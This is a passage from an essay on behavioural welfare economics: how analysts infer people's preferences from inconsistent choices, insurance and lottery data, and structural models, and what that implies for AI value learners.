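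So people seem to be consistent enough for the criterion to be useful, but its guidance can be precise and still be wrong. The choices of Steinhardt and Evans's smoker in denial never conflict, so the criterion would unambiguously rank smoking above quitting.

### Leaving out suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to shrink $G$, the set of situations that count. This can only add comparisons, because if choices between two options never conflict across a set of situations, they won't conflict across part of it. If the analyst drops the choices made with crisps in view, fruit ranks above crisps. Dropping the advance orders instead gives the opposite ranking. The ranking therefore depends on the analyst's justification for excluding some choices.

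Bernheim and Rangel's main criterion is that a choice is suspect if the person misunderstood the options. In their example, someone chooses $x$ when the options are described aloud, and $y$ when part of the description is written. If we learn that the room was dark, we trust the choice of $x$, since he may not have been able to read the writing. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although traffic comes from the right, and we don't infer from this that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a *mistake* as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices in situations that aren't suspect. On this definition, the person misunderstands the options but chooses correctly given that understanding.

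Evidence that someone misunderstood their options can come from outside the choice data. The person may admit to having overlooked something, or fail a simple quiz about the options. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel used neuroscience to argue that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when drug-related cues are present, so choices made without those cues are a better guide. Economists use such evidence only to decide which choices to leave out, and still base their judgment of the person's welfare on the choices that remain.

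This doesn't obviously help with the crisps, since she can see both foods and knows what they are. To exclude the choice she makes on the spot, an analyst would need evidence that the sight of crisps distorts her forecast of how much she will enjoy them, as Bernheim and Rangel believe happens with drugs. Whether it does is an empirical question. The analyst would also have to assume that choices based on distorted forecasts shouldn't count, which is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

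Bernheim and Rangel are more doubtful about letting people settle such conflicts themselves. We could ask her which of her choices to respect, but she has to answer at a particular time. If she answers a day ahead, she is making another advance choice, which can't show that advance choices are the ones to trust. Looking for coherent groups of choices has a similar weakness, because any group is coherent if it is small enough. Her advance orders agree with one another and so do her choices on the spot, so we can't use coherence to decide between them.

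### Benchmark frames and consistent choosers

An analyst can create a situation in which people are likely to choose well and use their choices there as a benchmark, instead of searching for suspect choices. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft did this for sales tax in *Salience and Taxation* (2009). American shops usually display prices without the tax and add it at the till. For three weeks, the researchers put tags on about 750 products in a Californian grocery store, showing the price with the 7.375% tax included. Sales of these products fell by about 8% compared with other products and other stores.

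The tags did not change what shoppers had to pay. If shoppers had previously ignored the tax completely, their usual sensitivity to prices implies that the tags would have cut sales by about 12%. The actual fall was smaller, which suggests that they had been responding to the tax as if it were about a third of its true size. With that estimate, an analyst can use purchases made without tags to infer how much people value the goods.

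*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) explains that Chetty and colleagues' study follows Bernheim and Rangel's approach by assuming that consumers maximise their utility when the price tag includes the tax. A survey gave this assumption some support. Most shoppers knew the tax rate, so the tags probably drew attention to something they already knew. But the unusual tags may also have put some people off, in which case choices made with them would understate how much shoppers wanted the goods.

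Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky used informed choices as their benchmark in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015). They told shoppers the running costs of different lightbulbs and compared what they were willing to pay before and after. They concluded that consumers' lack of information and attention might justify moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs but not a ban on traditional ones.

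Sometimes no frame is clearly the right one. More staff end up with a pension when their employer enrols them by default than when they have to sign up, and it is hard to say which arrangement better reflects what they want. In *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck start with the people who would make the same choice under either arrangement. Suppose 40% of staff have a pension when they must opt in and 90% when they must opt out. If nobody goes against the default merely because it is the default, 40% would enrol under either arrangement and 10% under neither. Four in five of the 50% who choose consistently therefore want a pension.

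This provides no direct evidence about the other half. The analyst can assume that they resemble consistent choosers of the same age and income, but they may follow the default because they care less about the decision or understand it less well. Goldin and Reck's method also assumes that consistent people choose what is good for them, which is not true of the smoker in denial.

In ordinary data, frames this informative may be too rare to affect a model's log loss much.

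### Modelling the process and inverting it

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not depend on the mental process behind a person's choices. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012), argue for using what is known about that process. The analyst specifies how preferences turn into choices, then looks for the preferences that would have produced the observed choices. A value learner does the same with its observation model.

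Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a well-known process of this kind in 2007. In their *shortlisting* model, a person eliminates options using one criterion and then picks from the rest using another. Other models assume that people choose their favourite among the options they notice. Under *limited attention*, removing an option that someone hasn't noticed doesn't change what else she notices. Under *overwhelming choice*, someone who notices an option on a long menu would also notice it on a shorter one.

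Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, show that all three can account for the same circular choices as in the lunch example. In terms of soup, salad and pasta, their explanations are:

| Process | Her ranking, best first | How it produces her choices |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | Pasta, soup, salad | She rules out pasta whenever salad is on the menu |
| Limited attention | Soup, salad, pasta | She overlooks soup when the only alternative is pasta, and overlooks pasta on the full menu |
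| Overwhelming choice | Salad, pasta, soup | She overlooks salad whenever soup is on the menu, and overlooks pasta too on the full menu |

Each explanation reproduces all four choices exactly but ranks a different dish first. (For shortlisting, the ranking is the one she applies after ruling dishes out, though an analyst might think her reason for ruling out pasta matters too.) In the last row salad is best, even though she never takes it when she could have soup. So a model can contradict a ranking on which all her choices agree. Bouacida and Martin note that an earlier paper on limited attention contains a conflict of this kind, and conclude that Bernheim and Rangel's criterion isn't completely free of model structure. Using the criterion amounts to assuming that people don't make the same mistake every time.

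Even if we assume one choice process, several rankings can fit the same choices. Akgün and Gerasimou found 12 versions of shortlisting that fit the four choices, 11 of limited attention and 6 of overwhelming choice. They narrow these down by preferring versions closer to ordinary rationality. If two versions have the same ranking, for instance, they keep the one in which the person notices more. This leaves three versions of each attention model. The rule is partly normative, as they acknowledge, because it assumes people pay as much attention as the data allow.

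They also applied the models to two experiments in which members of an online knitting community chose between patterns for dresses or ponchos. Of the 277 people who chose between dresses, 70% were consistent with a single ranking, as were 50% of the 336 who chose between ponchos. Among the rest, the limited attention model perfectly fitted 91% of the dress group and everyone in the poncho group. The shortlisting model fitted only about 5% and 10%.

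Limited attention fits the choices much better than the other models. But it also fits random choices much more often, and it usually leaves more candidate explanations of each person than shortlisting does. A single ranking fits these people only approximately, but each person typically has just one best-fitting ranking. Akgün and Gerasimou describe the trade-off as perfect fit with possibly poor identification.

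The right process may also differ between people. *The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory and its implications* (2017) found that no single model describes everyone's choices under risk, so inverting prospect theory for a whole population will misread some people.

### When the least popular option is the best

Frequency seems like a safe guide to preference when choices are noisy. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, construct a case in which it gives exactly the wrong answer. In their model, a person deliberates with probability $\alpha$ and picks the best option. The rest of the time she chooses intuitively, with probabilities proportional to a weight $w$ that measures how attractive or noticeable each option is:

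$$P(x \mid S)=(1-\alpha)\,\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{y\in S}w(y)}+\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is the best option in }S]$$

Here $S$ is the menu, and the last term is $\alpha$ for the best option and 0 for the others. The intuitive part is Boltzmann rationality with $w$ in place of $e^{\beta U}$.

Suppose a person chooses among four options, $x$, $y$, $z$ and $t$. She takes $x$ 40% of the time in every pair that includes it. From $\{x,y,z\}$ she takes $x$ 31.4% of the time and each of the others 34.3%, and likewise from $\{x,z,t\}$. So $x$ is the least popular option on every menu where the analyst has seen it. Yet if the model is right, she prefers $x$. She deliberates 20% of the time and then takes $x$ whenever it is available. The rest of the time she chooses intuitively, and each alternative has three times the intuitive weight of $x$.

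The evidence for this is how the odds change between menus. When the menu has only $x$ and $y$, the odds of $x$ over $y$ are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Adding $z$ raises them to 0.92. Under Boltzmann rationality, an extra option would take choices from $x$ and $y$ in proportion to their shares and leave the odds unchanged. In the dual-system model, the new option takes only intuitive choices, so $x$ keeps the full 20% it gets from deliberation. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that patterns like this in menus of two and three options identify the whole ranking, along with $\alpha$ and $w$.

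The model also makes the surprising prediction that $x$ becomes the most popular option when all four are available, with 28% of choices against 24% for each of the others. A plain Boltzmann model fitted to the smaller menus, with each menu equally common, would rank $x$ last and predict that it gets less than a quarter of the choices. Held-out data from larger menus could therefore expose the Boltzmann model's mistake, though held-out choices from the same small menus would show it much less clearly. Masatlioglu and Vu report that their model fits one real dataset, on choices between earlier and later rewards, better than several standard models.

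A better fit would support the formula but not its interpretation. Masatlioglu and Vu note that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise chooses as before. They have an objective recommendation in mind, but if a shop supplies the ranking, $x$ may be the product with the highest profit margin, and the intuitive choices may be the ones that reflect what the customer wants. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations in every menu. The data can determine $\alpha$, $w$ and the ranking, but treating that ranking as the customer's welfare requires the normative assumption that deliberate choices are the ones that count.

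### Is there a true preference to find?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole search for hidden preferences in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They say behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a rational agent with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's actions. Welfare analysis then means removing the distortions. They argue that psychology gives us no reason to think this inner agent exists.

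Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the woman in the canteen may still feel more like soup when soup is at the top of the menu. This isn't an error of reasoning, because logic doesn't dictate which dish to feel like. If she does, correcting all her errors would still leave preferences that vary with the order of the menu, and the analyst would have no stable ranking to recover.

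Bernheim had already developed one reply. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, he defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. On this view, the woman's choices guide policy because they are hers, and where they conflict, the analyst has less guidance. The analyst can also exclude a choice she made in the dark without assuming an inner agent, and need only judge that she misunderstood her options. I don't think this reply offers a good defence of model-based methods, though.

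 Those methods estimate a ranking that the person is supposed to have had all along, so they are more exposed to the objection.

A more modest reply is that coherence comes in degrees. Someone may have no stable ranking of soup and salad and still reliably prefer either to going hungry. Bouacida and Martin's results suggest that many comparisons are stable, at least in the settings they studied, but stable choices don't prove that an inner agent produced them. The dispute remains open. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim writes that he no longer agrees with all of his earlier positions, and that a reader of the literature might see the field as "a bit of free for all".

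If Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden are right about some choices, no single set of true values $U^*$ exists for those choices, so value-conditional accuracy is undefined and a better observation model can't fix that. A value learner could still return a partial ranking like Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves some comparisons undecided.

### Evidence from the brain

Different processes can produce the same choices, so measuring the process itself might help to identify which one produced them. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, works out when brain data can do this, with smoking as the main example. On one account, young people who take up smoking are following a consistent plan that weighs the pleasure against the later harms. On another, cues such as the sight of a packet temporarily make them give less weight to their long-run interests. According to Zhu,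 both accounts can imply the same pattern of uptake, response to expected price changes and stated wish to stop.

They can still differ in what they imply about *prediction errors*, the gaps between expected and actual reward that some dopamine neurons appear to signal. The probability of a person's choices and brain signals together is

$$P(\text{choices},\text{signals})=P(\text{choices})\times P(\text{signals}\mid\text{choices})$$

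If two models agree about choices, the first factor is the same for both. Zhu proves that, under certain assumptions about measurement, brain data can tell the models apart exactly when they imply different distributions of the underlying quantities given the choices. The proof is simple, but its assumptions are demanding. Both models must use the same kind of link between brain signals and prediction errors, and that link must be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a modeller could adjust it until either model fitted. Zhu concludes that existing studies of adolescents don't meet these conditions.

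Even perfect measurements would not determine which welfare criterion to use. In Zhu's model, people act on a weighted average of long-run and short-run utility. Suppose smoking a cigarette gives someone −1 unit of long-run utility and +2 of short-run utility. When a packet is in view, the long-run weight is 0.3, so the average is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 2 = 1.1, and he smokes. When it is out of sight, the weight rises to 0.8, the average falls to −0.4, and he doesn't. A law that hides the packets therefore makes him better off by 1 unit if welfare is long-run utility, but worse off by 2 if it is short-run utility.

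A scanner might one day reveal every number in that example, but it could not reveal which utility to use, because that choice plays no part in producing the behaviour or the brain signals. Zhu finds the same division in the case for Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026, which restricts sales by date of birth. The government's impact assessment used health as its standard, valuing each year of healthy life gained at £70,000, and used no brain measurements. Better brain measurements could have helped establish whether young smokers were acting on a plan or responding to cues, but the decision to count health and not the pleasure of smoking needed a different kind of argument.

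## What insurance and lottery data show about model choice

People's choices of insurance policies and lotteries are useful for comparing choice models because the outcomes are sums of money and researchers often know the odds. Economists have fitted many models to these choices, and the preferences they infer depend heavily on the model, even when the models predict almost equally well.

### Expected and rank-dependent utility

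Under *expected utility*, a person values a risky option by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For someone with wealth $M$ who may lose an amount $L$ with probability $p$, this gives

$$EU=p\,u(M-L)+(1-p)\,u(M)$$

All aversion to risk comes from the curvature of $u$, which makes each extra dollar worth a little less than the one before. Under *rank-dependent utility*, the person also distorts the probabilities. A *probability weighting* function $w$ takes the place of $p$:

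$$RDU=w(p)\,u(M-L)+(1-w(p))\,u(M)$$

With more than two outcomes, the person ranks them from worst to best. The weight on each outcome is the amount it adds to the weighted probability of doing that badly or worse.

Suppose a household will pay up to \$100 a year for full cover against a 5% chance of losing \$1,000. The average loss is only \$50, so something has to explain the other \$50. Expected utility explains it by curvature. With a common utility function, $u(m)=-e^{-am}$, the cover is worth

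$$z=\frac{1}{a}\log\left(p\,e^{aL}+1-p\right)$$

which comes to \$100 when the risk aversion $a$ is 0.00137. Someone this cautious would turn down a coin toss that wins \$1,000 or loses \$500, and would accept it only if the possible loss were \$407 or less. Rank-dependent utility can explain the same premium with no curvature at all, if the household gives the 5% chance a weight of 10%.

A second policy would distinguish between these two explanations. To insure against a 5% chance of losing \$100, the expected-utility household would pay at most \$5.34 and the rank-dependent household at most \$10. If the policies vary enough, researchers can use predictive fit to choose between the explanations.

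Some seemingly minor modelling choices affect how averse to risk people appear. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2016), in *Appendix to Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field*, point out that researchers who study insurance usually apply the weighting function to the worst outcome first, while those who study gambling start with the best. With one standard weighting function, a 40% chance of a loss gets a weight of 39% if the analyst starts from the worst outcome and 49% if they start from the best. People therefore look slightly drawn to the risk in the first case and averse to it in the second.

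### Fifteen models of the same choices

In *Judging Statistical Models of Individual Decision Making under Risk* (2014), Drichoutis and Lusk gave 100 Greek students a standard series of ten choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid €2 or €1.60, and lottery B paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same in both lotteries and varied from 10% to 100% across the ten choices. The students also made ten choices with prizes five times as large. Drichoutis and Lusk dropped 16 students who failed a comprehension check, which left 1,680 choices by 84 people.

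They fitted expected utility, rank-dependent utility, and a mixture in which some choices follow one and some the other. They combined each of these with three assumptions about error:

- *Fechner error* makes the odds of choosing a lottery depend on the difference between the two lotteries' utilities. One version of it is Boltzmann rationality.
- *Contextual utility* first divides that difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst prizes in the pair. This helps with the fault that Apesteguia and Ballester found in the logit model, where very cautious people look almost indifferent.
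- *Luce error* uses the ratio of the two utilities instead of the difference.

Fechner error and contextual utility each came in two versions with slightly different curves, bringing the total to fifteen models. To test them out of sample, Drichoutis and Lusk left out one student at a time, fitted each model to the other 83, and scored its predictions of the omitted student's choices.

The table gives the scores as log loss per choice, using the better version where there were two. Curvature is the $\omega$ of constant relative risk aversion, so positive numbers mean a dislike of risk. The last column gives the certain sum that is as good as a long shot under each fitted model. The long shot has a 10% chance of paying €3.85 and otherwise pays €0.10, for an average of €0.475.

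| Preferences | Error | Curvature | Log loss | Value of the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Fechner | 0.68 | 0.445 | €0.19 |
| Expected utility | Contextual | 0.60 | 0.434 | €0.20 |
| Expected utility | Luce | 0.60 | 0.452 | €0.20 |
| Rank-dependent | Fechner | 0.64 | 0.445 | €0.22 |
| Rank-dependent | Contextual | −0.04 | 0.425 | €0.10 |
| Rank-dependent | Luce | −0.50 | 0.421 | €1.23 |
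| Mixture | Contextual | 0.41 and −0.29 | 0.420 | €0.26 or €1.07 |

Under expected utility, the error assumption hardly affects the inferred curvature, which stays between 0.58 and 0.68 across all five versions, but under rank-dependent utility the curvature ranges from −0.50 to 0.65. Two rank-dependent models whose log loss differs by 0.004 give values for the long shot that differ by a factor of twelve. If it were sold for €1, one model would imply that buyers gain 23 cents and the other that they lose 90 cents.

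The design of the experiment explains much of this. A student with rank-dependent utility is indifferent between the lotteries when

$$\frac{w(p)}{1-w(p)}=\frac{u(1.60)-u(0.10)}{u(3.85)-u(2.00)}$$

where $p$ is the chance of the higher prize and $w$ applies to the better outcome. The probability at which students switch from A to B therefore supplies one equation. Multiplying all the prizes by five adds nothing, because under constant relative risk aversion the right side stays the same. Expected utility has one unknown, the curvature, so the switching point determines it. Rank-dependent utility has two, since a change in curvature can offset a change in the weighting function.

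The fitted models give similar switching points: 67% for expected utility with contextual error, 71% for rank-dependent utility with contextual error, and 73% for rank-dependent utility with Luce error. Separating curvature from weighting requires using how quickly choices shift as the probability rises, and the interpretation of that speed depends largely on the error assumption. The long shot was only ever paired with a lottery paying at least €1.60, so almost any model predicts that students will reject it.

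### Does the winner have the best claim?

The mixture with contextual utility had the best out-of-sample score, and Drichoutis and Lusk conclude that it fits the data better than any other model they examined. But its lead over the runner-up, rank-dependent utility with Luce error, is tiny. On average, the mixture assigned a probability of 65.7% to the choice a student made, compared with 65.6% for the runner-up.

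The models' ranking depends on the criterion. The Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters lightly, also favours the mixture, but the Bayesian criterion, which penalises them more, favours the runner-up. The mixture won on both criteria in Drichoutis and Lusk's 2012 draft, which did not include the ratio form of error that the published paper calls Luce. Adding that form changed the winner on the Bayesian criterion.

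Within rank-dependent utility, two standard tests for comparing models also give different results. Luce error scores higher on Vuong's test, which compares average log-likelihoods, while contextual utility scores higher on Clarke's test, which counts the choices each model predicts better. An analyst's choice of test would determine whether the long shot is worth €1.23 or €0.10.

The scores still give a value learner good reason to doubt expected utility with Fechner or Luce error, which predicts noticeably worse than the leading models. But the mixture's first place on this list is weak grounds for trusting its account of what people want. The mixture assigns 32% of choices to expected utility and 68% to rank-dependent utility, and it splits individual choices rather than students. Taken literally, this means the same student values the long shot at 26 cents on some occasions and €1.07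 on others, so someone deciding whether to sell her a ticket for 60 cents would get no single answer.

Drichoutis and Lusk say they are agnostic about how to interpret the mixing. Since all the students share one set of parameters, the two kinds of preference may belong to different students. An adviser would then need to know which kind of student was asking, and couldn't tell from the pooled estimates.

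### What a policy is worth to its buyer

Estimates of whether insurance is good for people depend directly on the curvature and weighting parameters. Harrison and Ng (2016), in *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, measure the gain by comparing the premium with the certain sum that the policy is worth to a person, given their attitude to risk and their beliefs about losses and payouts. The same method works for expected utility and for models in which people are optimistic or pessimistic about losses.

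The household that would pay \$100 to insure against a 5% chance of losing \$1,000 might pay \$8 to insure against a 5% chance of losing \$100. If expected utility describes the household, the smaller policy is worth \$5.34 and buying it was a mistake that cost \$2.66. If rank-dependent utility describes it, the policy is worth \$10 and the household gained \$2. The models also disagree about behaviour, because expected utility predicts that the household wouldn't buy the smaller policy at \$8. Observing more choices would therefore help an analyst decide which welfare estimate to believe.

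### Overweighted or misjudged risks

More data on choices may not help distinguish two explanations that differ only in why a probability is distorted. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied how households choose their insurance deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. They found that much of the risk aversion in these choices comes from distorted probabilities, because households give small risks far too much weight. The finding held when they let preferences vary between households.

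A household that knows the risk is 5% but gives it a weight of 10% behaves like one that wrongly believes the risk is 10%. With linear utility, both would pay up to \$100 to cover a \$1,000 loss and up to \$10 to cover a \$100 loss. Models of the two households would therefore have the same log loss on any dataset made up of such policies.

A regulator should treat the two households differently. Suppose both pay \$80 for the larger policy. If the extra weight is a genuine preference, the first household gains \$20, and the regulator should leave it alone. The second household would value the policy at \$50 if it knew the odds, so it loses \$30, and the regulator should tell it how rare the insured losses are.

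Another, more ordinary explanation is that the household has old pipes and its risk really is 10%. In *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences Using Choice from Insurance Menus*, Ericson, Kircher and colleagues show that, in a textbook model, choices from varied menus of policies can distinguish high risk from strong risk aversion without claims records or the assumption that people's expectations are correct. But choices can reveal only the risk a household acts on, so checking whether that risk is accurate requires other evidence, such as the condition of its pipes.

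Barseghyan and colleagues' *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (2013) proposes a way to tell overweighting from misjudgement. It needs lotteries with more than two outcomes, ranked differently in different lotteries. Suppose a household faces a 5% chance of a flood and a 10% chance of a car crash, never both, and its weighting function turns 5% into 10%, 10% into 15% and 15% into 20%. If the flood would cost more, it is the worst outcome and gets a weight of 10%. If the crash would cost more, the crash gets 15%, and the flood gets the 20% weight for either loss minus that 15%, or 5%. A household that instead believes floods are twice as likely as they are would give the flood 10% in both cases.

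Barseghyan and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated deductible choices. The method needs more variation than a single policy with two outcomes, a claim or no claim, can provide. An experimenter could instead tell people the true odds and see whether they still buy. Drichoutis and Lusk's students could see the odds on the screen, yet according to the winning model, most of their choices still overweighted small chances. This suggests that misjudged odds aren't the whole explanation in the laboratory, although a person can read "10%" and still not know how to use it.

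### Loss aversion as a third explanation

People may also pay too much for insurance because they hate to do worse than they expected. In one version of this idea, from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, the strength of the dislike is a single number, $\Lambda$. When Barseghyan and colleagues combine it with probability weighting, the effective weight on the loss becomes

$$\Omega(p)=w(p)\,[1+\Lambda(1-w(p))]$$

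An effective weight of 10% on a 5% risk could come from a probability weight of $w=10\%$ with no loss aversion, or from loss aversion of $\Lambda=1$ with $w=5.1\%$, which barely distorts the probability. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that for any amount of loss aversion, some weighting function reproduces each lottery's utility, however many outcomes the lottery has. Choices between lotteries therefore cannot distinguish loss aversion from probability weighting.

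If an analyst regards the pain of disappointment as real but overweighting as an error, the verdict on the \$80 policy depends on whether the buyer is loss averse. With no loss aversion, the policy is worth \$50 after the error is corrected, which is less than its price. With $\Lambda=1$ and the true probability, the effective weight is 0.05 × (1 + 0.95), or 9.75%, and the policy is worth \$97.50, which is more than its price.

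Drafts of *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, which uses choices in car and home insurance, show how easily a modelling assumption can hide the difficulty of separating loss aversion from probability weighting. One working-paper version reported no loss aversion and large probability weighting. The June 2011 version explains that the data identify only the overall distortion, and that separating the two requires strong assumptions about functional form. The published article makes the narrower claim that neither Kőszegi and Rabin's loss aversion nor a similar theory of disappointment can explain the estimated distortions on its own.

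*The empirical adequacy of cumulative prospect theory* attributes most apparently loss-averse choices to probability weighting, based on earlier studies and new experiments. This conclusion concerns outcomes that people experience as losses because of how someone frames them, and experimenters can vary the framing while keeping the money the same. It therefore doesn't conflict with the proof, which concerns losses relative to what people expected.

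### What employees did not know

Barseghyan and colleagues had only data on choices, but Handel and Kolstad (2013), in *Health Insurance for “Humans”*, also had a survey of what people knew when they chose. Their subjects worked for a firm with more than 50,000 employees, which offered two health plans. One was comprehensive, and the other had a high deductible and lower premiums but gave access to the same doctors and treatments. Many employees could have expected to save a lot of money with the high-deductible plan without much extra risk, but most chose the comprehensive plan.

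A model that includes only health risks and risk preferences can explain this only if employees are very averse to risk. Handel and Kolstad sent their survey to 4,500 employees and linked the answers to each person's plan and medical claims. About 20% wrongly believed that the comprehensive plan gave access to more doctors and treatments, and another 30% weren't sure. In the full model, employees who believed this valued the high-deductible plan roughly \$2,300 less than those who knew the truth did.

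Handel and Kolstad first estimated risk aversion from the choices alone. They then allowed for *inertia*, the tendency to stay in last year's plan, which they measured by comparing new employees with existing ones. Their full model also includes the survey answers about information and the hassle of using each plan. They express risk aversion as the largest loss an average employee would accept in a coin toss that could win \$1,000, so \$1,000 would mean no risk aversion.

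| Model | Largest acceptable loss | Cost of extra risk under the high-deductible plan | Price response needed to justify the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices and health risk | \$367 | \$511 | 0.280 |
| With inertia | \$813 | \$148 | 0.197 |
| With inertia and survey answers | \$920 | \$62 | 0.178 |

The third column gives the average welfare cost of risk if the firm moves everyone on the comprehensive plan to the other plan, relative to what the move would cost people who didn't mind risk. Most of the apparent risk aversion had other causes. Accounting for the survey answers also removed nearly all of the unexplained variation in risk aversion between employees, so a learner using only their choices would have mistaken differences in what employees knew for differences in how much they disliked risk.

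The firm made this switch in 2013. The last column shows how strongly people would have to cut medical spending in response to higher prices for the savings to outweigh the harm. A well-known RAND Corporation experiment estimated this response at 0.18, which is only just enough under the full model and too little under the other two. This comparison assumes that the care people give up is worthless. If they value it at the price they would pay under the high-deductible plan, the required response under the full model rises to 0.258, and the harm outweighs the savings under all three models.

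Adding the survey answers improved the fit considerably, and the 2015 article also reports that they are important predictors of choice. So the model that predicts better also seems closer to what employees want. But the improvement came from new information about each person, which a neural network given the same answers could also have used. Training the network to predict choices would not have required it to treat a false belief about doctors differently from a dislike of risk.

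Handel and Kolstad supply that reason by assuming that lack of information affects which plan people choose but not how well off they are once enrolled. This is hard to dispute for access to doctors, since the high-deductible plan offers the same doctors as the comprehensive one. It is somewhat uncertain whether lack of information influences the choice of plan or the reverse, because people who had already settled on the comprehensive plan had little reason to learn about the other. Handel and Kolstad ran several checks on this and still concluded that misinformation affects choices.

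Hassle is a harder case. An employee who strongly dislikes paperwork and expects eight hours of it under the high-deductible plan values that plan at about \$1,110 less. If the paperwork is real, the employee bears this cost, which is many times larger than the \$62 cost of risk. If the paperwork is imagined, the cost disappears on enrolment. Handel and Kolstad suspect that at least part of the expected hassle is misperception, and they calculated welfare under both assumptions. The figures in the table leave hassle out. The choice model fits equally well either way, because people act on the hassle they expect.

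They also warn that the direction of their result is specific to this firm. If employees had been misinformed about the comprehensive plan instead, leaving out the survey could have made them look less risk-averse than they were.

### Choices that fit neither model

Researchers can also measure risk preferences separately instead of inferring them from insurance choices. *Heterogeneity in health insurance choice* (Hermanns, Kairies-Schwarz and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that did this, following Harrison and Ng. Participants chose among six or twelve health plans in each of twelve rounds. The plans covered invented illnesses with known costs and probabilities, so nobody had private information about their health. Participants then chose between lotteries, and Hermanns and colleagues used the lottery choices to estimate a rank-dependent model for each person.

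They scored every plan choice twice, once by its average payout and once by the rank-dependent preferences the person had shown in the lotteries. Across all participants, the choices led to losses by both standards, though smaller ones than random choice would have caused. Some people lost money on average but lost little or nothing by their own preferences, so an adviser who looked only at average payouts would have corrected choices that suited them. Others did well on average payouts, perhaps because they just took the lowest premium, but badly by their own preferences.

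Hermanns and colleagues treat rank-dependent utility as the normative standard, so a person who overweights a 1% risk is entitled to pay more to insure against it. Someone who counts overweighting as an error would judge the insurance by its average payout instead. The Hermanns data can't show which view is right, for the reasons welfare economists have given about mistakes in general.

A substantial share of participants lost by both standards. Hermanns and colleagues suggest that these people made errors or used strategies that neither model can identify. Some may have found it too difficult to compare twelve plans with different premiums, deductibles and covered illnesses.

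The lotteries used to measure risk preferences can also be difficult to understand. In Drichoutis and Lusk's study, 16 of 100 students failed a comprehension check that offered a choice between €2 and €3.85, both for certain. Risk attitudes can't explain a wrong answer, because neither option was risky. Excluding those students was sensible, but the other 84 also had to answer harder questions in the same format. If some of them were confused too, their confusion would have appeared in the fitted models as noise, curvature or probability weighting, depending on the error assumption.

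## Which models stay valid when circumstances change

In 2013, the firm in Handel and Kolstad's study dropped its comprehensive health plan and moved everyone to the high-deductible one. Beforehand, its managers could have asked how many employees would pick each plan the next year if the firm did nothing, how much medical care employees would use after the switch, and whether the switch would make them better off.

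Testing a model on held-out choices shows how well it predicts next year's enrolment if conditions stay the same. Predicting the use of care after the change requires a model with *structural invariance*, meaning its parameters stay the same when a policy or the environment changes. Judging whether the change helps also requires an account of what employees value.

### Why a value learner needs more than prediction

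Invariance is always relative to some set of changes. Heckman (2010) notes in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* that economists originally called a relationship structural if it stayed the same under a particular class of interventions. The woman who feels a two-unit temptation towards crisps might be just as tempted after a price rise, but less tempted if the crisps came in a plain bag.

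A value learner usually can't assume that people's circumstances will stay the same, because it acts on what it infers, and its actions change those circumstances. The smart pantry learned about its owner while the owner was deliberately keeping only small bags of Doritos in the kitchen. When it ordered large bags, it changed the conditions it had learned under.

Good predictions under the old conditions also say little about whether a change helps. Kleinberg and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people who were disconnected from social media ended up happier. The platforms may have predicted these people's clicks very well, but only the experiments showed what happened without the platforms. (Happiness may not be all that people value.)

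Heckman adds that people choose based on what they expect and may regret the choice once they know the outcome. A student's expectations explain why she enrolled in college, but an analyst who wants to know whether enrolling was good for her also has to consider how it turned out.

### How much structure a decision needs

The economist Jacob Marschak argued in 1953 that many policy questions can be answered by knowing only certain combinations of a model's parameters, provided that those combinations are invariant. These combinations are often much easier to identify than the individual parameters. Heckman calls this principle Marschak's Maxim.

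One of Heckman's examples shows how it works. Suppose people go to college if the extra earnings they expect exceed the cost. A researcher wants to know how many more would go if the expected gain rose by \$1,000, but the gain has never changed. Tuition fees have. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The decision depends only on the gain minus the cost, so a \$1,000 increase in the gain has the same effect as a \$1,000 cut in fees.
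2. Past changes in fees show how enrolment responds to cost. Say a \$1,000 cut raised it from 40% to 43%.
3. A \$1,000 increase in the expected gain should therefore also raise enrolment from 40% to 43%.

The only assumption behind the forecast is that people treat a dollar of expected earnings like a dollar of fees. The researcher doesn't need to know how much anyone enjoys studying, or how anyone's earnings would turn out. A black-box predictor given the gain and the fee as separate inputs could not learn the effect of the gain, because the gain was the same in all its data.

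If only fees change, and they stay within the range already observed, the researcher can predict how students will respond from their past responses, without using the theory. To find out whether students benefit, the researcher needs to know more, including burdens other than fees, such as how much students dislike exams.

The maxim also implies that some gaps in identification are harmless. An assistant choosing whether to pack fruit or crisps for someone needs to know which she prefers. It doesn't need to know the size of the difference or the rationality constant $\beta$, and her choices reveal only the product of the two.

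### A tax cut that nobody has tried

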